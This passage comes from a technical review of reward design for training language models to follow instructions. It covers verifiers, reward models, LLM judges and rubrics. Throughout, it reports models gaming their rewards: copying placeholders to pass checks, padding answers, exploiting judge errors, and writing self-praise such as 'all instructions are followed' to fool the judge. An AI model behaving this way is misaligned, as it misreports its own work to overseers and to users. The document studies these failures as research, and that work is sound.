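| Multipliers, separate normalisation | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 257 |
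| Multipliers with PPO | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% | 328 |

Multipliers with separate normalisation gave more correct answers than GDPO at every model size. The 7B model's answers were also twice as long as with GDPO, so its improvement partly reflects trading brevity for correctness. The 3B model's answers were only 6% longer.

The researchers also trained a model to plan the path of a car. The benchmark multiplies several safety conditions by a weighted average of other qualities, so a single violation reduces the score to zero. Using this score as the reward lowered the model's own score from 0.651 to 0.612 on real driving scenes. Using multipliers with separate normalisation instead raised it to 0.774. Girgis and colleagues explain that when one condition fails, a product gives no information about other improvements. However, three of the four fixed-weight sums they tried did even worse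 than the product, so the result is stronger evidence for adjustable weights than against products.

None of these experiments combined writing constraints with the quality of open-ended answers, which raises further problems. If the target applies to average quality, good answers to easy prompts can make up for empty answers to hard ones. The target may also be impossible to meet if a constraint rules out high quality, as the ban on repeated words does for a recipe. The multiplier then keeps rising, and training gives the constraints less and less weight. A multiplier also doesn't correct a faulty score, because answer D still counts towards the target as a good answer.

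### Separate training stages

Developers can also train on the two scores one after the other instead of combining them. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides constraints into soft ones, such as an encouraging tone, and hard ones that a program can check. The first stage uses a form of DPO with several rejected answers instead of one. The model learns to prefer an answer that follows the whole instruction over three that omit or reverse its soft constraints. The second stage uses GRPO, with the average of the hard-constraint checks as the reward.

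The training set has 31,088 prompts, about 70% of them in Chinese, with an average of 7.8 constraints each. Both stages improved the share of IFBench prompts on which the model met every constraint, under loose scoring:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| Preference stage only | 42.5% | 38.7% |
| Verifier stage only | 41.2% | 45.6% |
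| Both stages | 48.3% | 52.0% |

To test whether the division into soft and hard constraints mattered, Hong and colleagues also ran DPO and then RLVR on all the constraints. Trained this way, the Qwen model scored 45.1% on IFBench, compared with 48.3% for STAIF. The difference is about ten of the 300 prompts, and each result comes from a single training run.

Hong and colleagues say that STAIF does not sacrifice quality to satisfy the checks, citing scores on general benchmarks that stayed level or improved. On MT-Bench, the Qwen model went from 7.4 to 7.5 and the Tülu model from 6.3 to 7.1. But, as with AlpacaEval, steady scores on prompts without added constraints do not show whether the constrained answers were any good. The Tülu model had also had no earlier preference training, and there is no MT-Bench score from between the two stages, so the first stage could have raised its score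 above 7.1 and the second could have lowered it.

Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu 3 model had also gone through preference training before its verifier stage, and it then lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval win rate, so putting the preference stage first does not by itself protect what the model learned there. STAIF may do better because its constraints suit the requests. Its researchers used records of real user prompts to decide which kinds of constraint to attach to which kinds of task, while IF-RLVR attaches them at random.

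### Moving along the Pareto frontier and moving beyond it

All these methods have settings that trade some constraint satisfaction for quality, so a gain in one measure doesn't show that a method is better. Suppose each trained model is a point on a chart of constraint satisfaction against response quality. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. Moving along the frontier gives up some of one measure to gain some of the other, while moving the frontier outward requires a combination that no earlier model could match.

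In Yoon and colleagues' tests, a stronger KL penalty improved quality but reduced constraint satisfaction. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with only the verifier reward, raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.05 brought quality back from 2.16 to its starting level of 3.98, but constraint satisfaction fell from 41.44% to 23.00%, barely above the 22.22% before training. Their own method beat the β = 0.05 run on both measures, with 28.78% constraint satisfaction and a quality score of 4.01, but satisfied far fewer constraints than the β = 0.001 run.

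Random mixing is a simple baseline for such comparisons. A developer who sent half of all prompts to the starting model and half to the model trained with the weak penalty would get about 31.8% constraint satisfaction and a quality rating of 3.07, without any new method. Changing the proportions gives every point on the straight line between the two models' results. At 28.78% constraint satisfaction, that line gives a quality rating of 3.36, so a result of 4.01 is an improvement on mixing.

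On AIME, Liu and colleagues found that making the length reward conditional under GDPO made the model more accurate but also made it break the length limit more often, which is movement along the frontier. Switching from standard GRPO to GDPO with the same conditional reward moved the frontier outward, because it improved both measures. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 57.7%, and the share of answers that were too long fell from 29.2% to 12.3%.

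The chart is only as reliable as its quality measure. If the quality axis uses the score the model was trained on, a model that produces many answers like D will appear to have moved the frontier outward even though its answers have become emptier.

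## Adding a preference reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues presented evidence that IF-RLVR lowers quality and proposed adding a bonus from a preference reward model as a remedy. The verifiers check the constraints, and the reward model scores whether the answer serves the request. They used an openly available 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Tülu 3 family.

### The rule

Let V be the verifier reward and S the reward model's score. The final reward is

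- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score over a large set of examples. It is on the reward model's scale, not the 1 to 10 scale of the judge ratings.

On a prompt with one constraint, a passing answer gets 2 if it scores above 7 and 0.5 otherwise. A failing answer gets 0, however good it is. On prompts with several constraints, the effect depends on how V is scaled. Pyatkin and colleagues use a weighted sum but do not report the weights. The table below shows the final reward on a prompt with four constraints, first with V as a plain sum and then as a mean, which Yoon and colleagues use.

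| Constraints met | Sum, S above 7 | Sum, S at most 7 | Mean, S above 7 | Mean, S at most 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 of 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the sum, clearing the threshold is worth one and a half constraints, so an empty answer that meets all four earns more than a good answer that meets one or two. Under the mean, a good answer that meets one constraint earns more than an empty answer that meets all four. But an empty answer that meets one constraint earns less than an answer that meets none, which gives the model an incentive to meet none. A developer who switches from the sum to the mean therefore has to rescale the bonus and the deduction.

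The deduction matters because GRPO compares each answer with the others for the same prompt. Suppose a prompt has one constraint and, of eight answers, four fail it, two pass with a high score and two pass with a low score. The advantages are +1.68 for the high-scoring passing answers, −0.15 for the low-scoring passing answers and −0.76 for the failures. Without the deduction, the low-scoring passing answers would have an advantage of +0.30, so the update would reinforce them.

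But this protection works only if at least one good answer passes. If the four passing answers all score below 7, they earn 0.5 and the failures earn 0. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as without the reward model. Such groups are most likely with hard constraints, where most passing answers are short, so the rule is weakest where verifier-only training does the most damage.

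### What the combined run kept and recovered

Pyatkin and colleagues report results for this rule after 1,100 training steps. They do not name the starting model, but the improvement they report is consistent with starting from the Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint, which the table uses as the baseline.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
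| Verifier reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier reward and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined run kept 5.0 of the 11.1 points (45%) that verifier-only training had gained on IFEval, and 4.5 of the 19.1 points (24%) gained on IFBench. It avoided 10.3 of the 12.2 points (84%) that verifier-only training had lost on AlpacaEval. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the combined model as "slightly lower" on instruction following, which understates the gap on both benchmarks, especially IFBench, where it is 14.6 points behind the verifier-only model.

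The two runs differed in more than the reward. The combined run used 8 samples per prompt and an effective batch size of 512. The paper's general set-up used 16 samples per prompt and ran 2,000 steps in about a day; the paper does not give its effective batch size. If the verifier-only model followed that set-up, it trained for nearly twice as many steps as the combined run.

The number of samples matters most for hard constraints. At the 7% pass rate of the earlier example, 56% of groups of eight contain no passing answer, compared with 31% of groups of sixteen. The combined run may therefore have learned less about IFBench's constraints for reasons unrelated to the reward model. It may also have kept more of its AlpacaEval score simply because it stopped earlier.

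Another experiment in the same paper supports this suspicion. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO using 31,751 prompts. The GRPO run that started from the DPO checkpoint used only a verifier reward and scored 89.65 on IFEval and 30.6 on IFBench. A model can therefore reach about 30 on IFBench without a reward model. There is no AlpacaEval score for that run, so it is unknown whether the model also kept most of its general quality.

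A model trained with the combined reward can give better general answers but satisfy constraints less well than the main verifier-only model. The comparison cannot show how much of either difference came from the reward model. The most useful control for measuring this would be a verifier-only run with the same batch size and number of samples, evaluated at 1,100 steps.

Pyatkin and colleagues also do not report judge ratings of the combined model's answers to IFBench prompts, so they provide no direct evidence that the rule prevents answers that meet the constraints but do not help.

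### Preferences that come with the score

A reward model's training data reflect raters' habits as well as their judgements of quality. If the raters tended to choose answers that were longer, sounded confident or agreed with them, the model learns to score those features highly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that users often prefer lengthy answers and that reward models learn this bias.

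*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* describes a training run that the bias came to dominate. Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO on a reward model's score alone, made its answers longer by inventing further questions and answering those too. A user who asks one question may get several unwanted replies, each fluent and accurate.

Training the reward model on more relevant preferences did not help. The same team added comparisons from their company's own traffic to the reward model's training data. On their in-house test, the language model they then trained scored lower than one trained with the general reward model (68.6 compared with 70.7) and gave longer answers (an average of 362 tokens compared with 286). They suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features of style from the new preferences.

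Verifier-only training often makes answers too short. Adding such a score can make them too long instead, because a length-biased reward model favours longer answers. The two errors may partly cancel, and the result would score well on AlpacaEval if its judge shared the length bias. But how far they cancel depends on the prompt. When the constraint sets a minimum length, both rewards favour padding.

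A fixed threshold creates a separate problem because reward models learn only from score differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 3 to every score for one prompt would leave those differences unchanged, so training does not ensure that a score of 7 means the same quality on every prompt. Scores may still be roughly comparable across prompts, since one network produces them all.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* removes this problem by setting a separate threshold for each prompt. Passing answers that score below the threshold lose reward, and any shift in a prompt's scores moves its threshold too. This does not remove a bias towards length, because the threshold is based on the larger model's answers, which may also be long.

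### Over-optimisation of a learned score

Before RLVR existed, researchers had studied what happens when training optimises a language model heavily against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the standard experiment in 2022. Paying people to rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised language models against a proxy, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

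*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes an experiment that plotted the two scores against the KL divergence from the starting model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This happened both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the gold model was only a substitute for human labels, so the experiment does not directly measure what people would think of the answers.

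*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a useful proxy score can rank the worst answer first. Three possible answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and values of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on an irrelevant feature, such as length. The proxy score is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times the feature, so the answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy puts the first two answers in the correct order but ranks the third above both.

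Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score / λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Suppose the model initially gives the three answers 50%, 49% and 1% of the time.

| λ | Share of the worst answer | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 0.03 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
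| 0.005 | 52% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.002 | 99.8% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, the model mainly replaces the mediocre answer with the best one. Once it has almost stopped giving the mediocre answer, it can raise the score further only by giving the worst answer more often. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady improvement from the first row of the table to the last.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that are wrong about different parts of the quality range and concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers. A proxy that ranked about the top 10% of answers correctly but misjudged most of the rest still came close to the best possible win rate with moderate optimisation. The damage in the three-answer example also came entirely from the top of the ranking.

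This finding offers some support for the threshold in the IFBench rule. Every passing answer that scores above 7 gets the same bonus, so the model gains nothing by raising its score from 8 to 12, a range where the reward model may be least reliable. But training also stops encouraging real improvement once an answer clears the threshold. The threshold also does not help when the reward model wrongly gives an empty answer a score of 8.

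Errors don't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that overstates every answer's quality by the same amount. Such a proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. With a fixed threshold of 7, however, the same error could lift every answer above the threshold and make the bonus useless.

The most direct recent evidence comes from outside instruction following. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, with a reward model's score as the only reward. They measured quality on external benchmarks instead of with a gold reward model.

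The score on MindEval, a clinical counselling benchmark, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The score on EQ-Bench, which was used for creative writing, peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. The reward model's score kept rising in both runs. The peaks are probably slightly too high because each is the best of several checkpoints, but changes in the text also suggest that the decline was real. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

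Between the peak and the last part of training, clinical accuracy on MindEval fell by only 0.12 points, while the score for faults typical of AI-written communication fell by 0.77. A single reply that starts with "Okay" has nothing wrong with it, but repeating that opening across replies is a fault, and a reward model cannot detect it because it scores one answer at a time.

Baldo and colleagues trained on the raw reward-model score, without verifiers or a threshold, so exploiting the reward model could raise the reward more than it could under the IFBench rule. Their experiment suggests that over-optimisation is a realistic risk under that rule, but it does not measure how large the risk is.

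### Better reward models and ensembles

A more accurate reward model should help, but accuracy on a general benchmark does not reliably predict how training turns out. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy was a good guide for best-of-n sampling but was necessary, not sufficient, for good results in reinforcement learning. It recommends copying the recipe of a successful reward model within one's own training set-up instead of downloading the top-ranked model. Part of the reason may be that training changes the answers the reward model has to score, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers may never have seen anything like "config" or a page of repeated keywords.

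Developers can retrain the reward model on the new answers. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining with fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on behaviours found in earlier runs, but this did not prevent further reward hacking.

Another approach, which Coste and colleagues studied in 2023, is to train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Suppose three models score a good answer at 7, 7 and 6 and an empty one at 9, 9 and 3. The empty answer has the higher average, 7.0 to 6.7. If the reward is instead the lowest of the three scores, the good answer gets 6 and the empty one gets 3. Under the IFBench rule, a developer could require every model's score to exceed the threshold.

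An ensemble protects only against errors that its members do not share. If all three models learned from preferences that favoured long answers, they will all overrate long answers, and even the lowest score will be too high. Ensembles also need more memory and computation during training. Baldo and colleagues doubt that any combination of reward models can prevent every exploit during training. Pyatkin and colleagues used a single reward model, so their results do not show whether an ensemble would have kept more of the gain on IFBench.

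### A good balance or only a trade-off

Pyatkin and colleagues call combining the two rewards a good solution for balancing constraints against the rest of the instruction. Guo and colleagues object that it merely trades instruction following for general performance and does not fix the root cause of reward hacking.

Random mixing, the baseline from the previous section, is one way to judge the two claims. The released Tülu 3 model, whose reinforcement learning used only verifiable rewards, scores 82.4 on IFEval, 28.9 on IFBench and 34.5 on AlpacaEval. Sending 7% of prompts to the verifier-only IF-RLVR model and the rest to the released model would give about 30 on IFBench and 33.6 on AlpacaEval. This would match the combined run on IFBench and beat it by two points on AlpacaEval, without any new training.

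On IFEval, by contrast, the combined run does better than the mixture. To reach 86.1, the mixture would need to send about 38% of prompts to the IF-RLVR model, which would lower its AlpacaEval score to about 29.5, two points below the combined run. This calculation is approximate, particularly if the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, and differences of two points may be noise. But it suggests that any real advance was confined to constraints like those in training, while the results on unfamiliar constraints support Guo and colleagues.

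Guo and colleagues' argument about the root cause is less convincing. The verifier reward fails because it ignores the request, and a reward model addresses this, though imperfectly, by scoring the answer against the prompt. Their own intent check addresses the same omission with a different imperfect measure.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Tülu 3* (Lambert et al.) advises against adding reward-model scores to verifiable rewards, because those rewards alone gave better results and the scores seemed to introduce noise. However, half of its training prompts were math problems, where a correct answer completes the task and a reward model has less to add.

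*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* reached the opposite conclusion for constraints. Training a Qwen3-32B model with only the verifier produced minimal, empty answers, so the team adopted the reward-model deduction. The resulting model improved from 78.7% to 82.7% on ruIFEval and from 92.5 to 94.9 on a Russian test of general answers, but fell from 66.0 to 64.3 on the company's own test. These results count against the idea that better compliance always reduces general quality.

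Yoon and colleagues did not repeat the IFBench experiment. Their version of the rule uses an LLM judge instead of the reward model and deducts nothing for low scores.

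## LLM judges, intent checks and rubrics as the added term

A reward model reduces what it has learned about preferences to one number. With an LLM judge, developers can write down what they mean by quality, either as a single question (does this answer do what the user asked?) or as a rubric, and revise the wording when it fails. The question or rubric can fail because the judge misapplies it or because it leaves something out, and these faults need different fixes.

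### How IntentCheck works

Guo and colleagues make a judge's verdict a second condition for the reward. Scripts check the hard constraints in their training prompts, and an LLM judge checks the soft ones, such as tone, with a list of yes-or-no questions. For IntentCheck, the judge answers a further question about the request itself. In the main runs, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the judge for both the soft constraints and IntentCheck.

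1. Before training, a language model separates each instruction into its task and its constraints, and sorts the constraints into hard and soft.
2. During training, the model writes five answers to the full instruction.
3. Scripts check the hard constraints, and the judge goes through the questions for the soft ones.
4. The judge receives the answer together with a version of the instruction that leaves out the strict constraints. It checks whether the answer achieves the core aim of the instruction, whether it is coherent, whether it suits the type of instruction (a question, a task or a creative request) and whether it is safe.
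5. The judge writes out its findings and ends with YES or NO. A single failed check means NO.
6. The answer earns 1 if it passes the scripts, the soft-constraint questions and the intent check, and 0 otherwise.

This is the AND rule, with a YES from the judge in place of a quality threshold. A script passes both a copied `<<title>>` and a real blog title. The judge is given only the request for a title and should reject the copy, so only the real title should earn the reward.

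Hiding the strict constraints from the judge stops it from giving credit for format, but can also lead it to reject honest attempts, such as the tiramisu recipe with no repeated words. The judge prompt also allows no partial credit. Guo and colleagues do not report how often their judge rejected good answers.

IntentCheck also sets only a minimum standard. A dull title and an excellent one both earn 1, so the reward doesn't favour the better one.

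An all-or-nothing reward needs prompts on which some answers succeed. Guo and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer each candidate prompt eight times and kept the prompt only if one to four of the answers passed the scripts and soft-constraint questions. When they left in the prompts that were too hard, the 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score after training was 4.6 points lower.

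### What IntentCheck changed

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. IFEval is the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint under strict scoring. The general average covers 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Training | IFEval | General average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.64 | 66.95 |
| Without IntentCheck | about 90.0 | not given |
| With IntentCheck, 32B judge | 83.73 | 67.18 |
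| With IntentCheck, 7B judge | 81.89 | 64.70 |

The paper does not name the model behind the 90.0, but its other tests of IntentCheck use the 7B model. If this one does too, training gained 17.4 points on IFEval without the check and 11.1 with it. The 6.3-point difference overstates the loss, because IFEval's program counts an answer like `<<title>>` as a pass. If training with IntentCheck replaces some of these answers with real attempts that fail, the score falls even though the model has become more useful. Ratings of the passing answers would show how much of the difference came from such replacements.

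The hack rates come from different configurations, so they do not form a single sequence. The Macro Hack Rate, the share of trap prompts on which an answer matches a listed shortcut, peaked at 65.74% when the 7B model trained on script checks alone, without IntentCheck, soft-constraint questions or a KL penalty. The paper's introduction also reports that IntentCheck reduced the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%, but does not specify the model or training stage. Adding the soft-constraint questions lowered the rate only slightly, so a 7B run with those questions but no IntentCheck should have peaked far above 14.53%. The 14.53% and 7.60% figures therefore probably come from another model or another point in training.

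Runs without IntentCheck had high hack rates even with a KL penalty. Adding IntentCheck reduced the rate substantially even with a 7B judge, which was evidently large enough to recognise that `<<title>>` is not a title. The 32B judge did only slightly better.

The general average fell by 2.25 points when the 7B model judged answers from a model of the same kind, but rose by 0.23 with the 32B judge. The judge also marks the soft constraints, so the loss may have come from the smaller judge's errors there rather than from IntentCheck. Consistent with this, the general average fell to 64.03 when Guo and colleagues kept the 32B judge but replaced the list of questions for each soft constraint with a single question.

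None of the 12 benchmarks measures how helpful an open-ended answer is. WildBench, a benchmark of real-world requests, comes closer. The 7B model's score on it rose from 18.32 to 30.72 after training with the 32B judge, but that same judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, also graded the WildBench answers.

FollowBench, where GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers, is a more independent test. The 7B model's average rose from 52.0% to 56.1%. Its score on format instructions rose from 60.7% to 73.3%, but its score on content instructions fell from 57.6% to 48.8%. The 32B model improved slightly on content, from 69.6% to 71.2%. Evidently, an intent check can stop a model from copying placeholders but still not protect all the content a user asks for.

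### How often judges miss a broken constraint

Zeng and colleagues measured how well judges detect broken constraints. They had three experts label an untrained model's answers to 200 prompts, half with hard constraints from IFEval and half with soft ones from CFBench. The experts agreed closely on hard constraints (Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat less on soft ones (0.78).

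Precision, in its usual sense, is the share of answers the judge passed that the experts also passed. Recall here is the share of non-compliant answers that the judge caught. The table gives both for soft constraints, first with the judge assessing all of a prompt's constraints together and then one at a time.

| Judge | Precision, together | Recall, together | Precision, one at a time | Recall, one at a time |
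|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 63.8% | 88.7% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 78.2% | 33.1% | 83.9% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.5% | 20.9% | 83.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.8% | 12.3% | 75.8% | 39.3% |

The precision figures overstate how well the judges perform. Combined with the recall figures, they imply that at most about 30% of the answers broke a soft constraint, so a judge that passed every answer would have a precision of at least 70%. Qwen2.5-32B did hardly better than that when it assessed the constraints together.

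A rule checker reached 96.0% precision and 81.2% recall on hard constraints, compared with 76.5% and 30.6% for Qwen3-32B. An LLM judge is a poor replacement for a script when a script can check the condition.

Low recall weakens the training signal in GRPO. Suppose four of eight answers comply and the judge catches one of the four that don't, about as many as Qwen3-32B would catch with its recall of 20.9%. Seven answers earn 1 and one earns 0. Each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38, so the update reinforces the three undetected failures as strongly as the four good answers.

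Judges also do worse on prompts with more constraints. Going from one soft constraint to two lowered precision by 2.5 points and recall by 5.6, and both tended to fall further as the number grew.

Guo and colleagues used a judge from the Qwen2.5-32B family, the weakest in the table. They gave it one soft constraint at a time, so the 39.3% recall is the closer comparison for that part of their reward. These figures do not measure how well IntentCheck works, because it is a broader check and a copied placeholder is easier to notice than a slightly wrong tone.

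### Whether training exploits a judge's mistakes

A judge can make mistakes without being exploitable. Zeng and colleagues trained a model on hard constraints and, with a set probability, changed the reward to a pass regardless of what the scripts found. Test scores did not drop when this probability was 10% or less, but they generally declined as it rose further. Because these false passes were random, no style of answer could make them more likely. A real judge's mistakes depend on the text, so training can lead the model to write more of the kind of text that triggers them.

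Zeng and colleagues argue that this happened when a judge was the only source of reward. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on soft constraints alone, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, produced rewards about 4% higher than training on hard constraints, but test scores about 2% lower.

This comparison is weak evidence of reward hacking, because the two runs used different prompts and different checkers. Soft constraints may be easier to meet, and a lenient judge gives high rewards from the first step. Three of the five test benchmarks also contain only hard constraints, which favours the model that trained on them. The model trained with the judge still improved, from a starting average of 51.6 to 55.2. A clearer sign of exploitation would be a growing gap between the judge's verdicts and those of an independent assessor on the same answers.

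To make rewards more accurate, Zeng and colleagues removed prompts that the model never satisfied during a short trial run, and limited the rest to one soft constraint each. The 7B model's average rose from 57.3 with the original mixture to 62.7 with the first change and 64.8 with both. Fewer judge calls also shortened each training step for the 32B model from 19.6 minutes to 8.2.

### Answers that praise themselves

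An LLM judge reads the answer in the same input as the criteria, so a claim in the answer can influence the verdict. A script that counts words is unaffected by what the answer claims.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports reward hacking during the training of Llama 4 Maverick on a reward made only of rubric results. One fine-tuned model wrote a rubric for each prompt, and another served as the judge. An answer earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Early in the project, the trained model began to add statements such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving a high reward.

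In one example, a teacher asks for number jokes for a kindergarten class. After each joke, the model adds a note in brackets saying which requirement it meets, such as mentioning a number or including a vegetable. After the last joke, it lists the requirements again and claims to have met them, then revises one joke and reprints the whole set until the text breaks off.

He and colleagues responded by adding two criteria to every rubric:

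- The answer must be clean, with no strange artefacts such as a long self-evaluation.
- The answer must be complete, so that its last sentence is not cut off.

With these criteria, the model wrote five jokes and stopped. He et al. say that the change fully addressed the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples and do not count how often self-praise occurred before and after.

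They also trained the judge on human verdicts, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.515 to 0.728 against human labels, about the same as the 0.723 of o3-mini, the judge they used for evaluation. In their example, the user asked for a dragon's invitation to a child's birthday party with only five exclamation marks. The model trained with the original judge wrote the invitation, tried to count the marks and rewrote the text several times. The model trained with the improved judge wrote one clean invitation, but it still broke the constraint by using ten exclamation marks, an error that a one-line script would have caught.

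The trained model met every criterion in 58.1% of cases on the AdvancedIF benchmark, up from 51.4%. Its score rose from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, but barely changed on IFEval (89.9 to 90.0). Rewarding the share of criteria met, instead of giving a reward only when all were met, gave only 53.6% on AdvancedIF. The paper also reports 55.7% for an equal mix of the two rewards, but the three category scores it lists for that run average 52.8%, so it is uncertain whether the mix did better than rewarding the share alone.

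These benchmark scores measure compliance with rubrics similar to those used in training, so they do not show whether the answers improved in ways the rubrics left out.

### Measuring errors by the training judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, with no script checks. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the training judge marked as met.

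For both medicine and science, the researchers ran the same training twice, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in the reward. In tests before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

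Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the judge starts to credit ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The rate counts only criteria that the judge did not credit at the previous checkpoint, so it mainly reflects what training is changing.

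| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. In the medical setting with this judge, their exploitation rate also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

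HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, provides an outside check. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

The evidence that the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also exploited is weaker, because this judge agreed with human experts about as well as the individual panel members did. It scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement, and the panel members scored between 79 and 81. When the panel rejects a credit this judge gave, the panel may therefore be wrong. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medical criteria and 75 on science, so the panel is a better reference for checking that judge.

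Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 53,447 criteria that judges had wrongly marked as met. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific claim. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes. Splitting criteria with several parts into separate ones might therefore help with any judge, though the study did not test this.

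Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the study also proposes a cheaper warning sign. The trained model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, the narrowing closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the narrowing stopped or reversed in mid-training, when the training reward still gave no reason to end the run. The method requires that the model write good answers when it can see the rubric, and no one has tested it on program-checked constraints.

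### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether a strong judge was enough. For 500 medical prompts, the panel of three judges compared the model's answers before training with its answers at the end of the strong-judge run. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model did worse.

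| Aspect | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a safety warning, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the answer to avoid errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Advice to consult a professional and similar warnings increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

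Answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When a prompt's answers met more presence criteria, they also tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

The judges' preference for the starting model partly reflects their instructions. In the prompt without the rubric, they are asked to rate conciseness as one of five aspects and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A different prompt might have produced a smaller gap, but the fall in factual correctness would still be a real loss in medical advice.

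The stronger judge reduced the decline in overall rating but did not eliminate it. In a comparison across all four runs, the rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The rubrics may not explain all of the remaining decline, since the strong judge also makes some mistakes.

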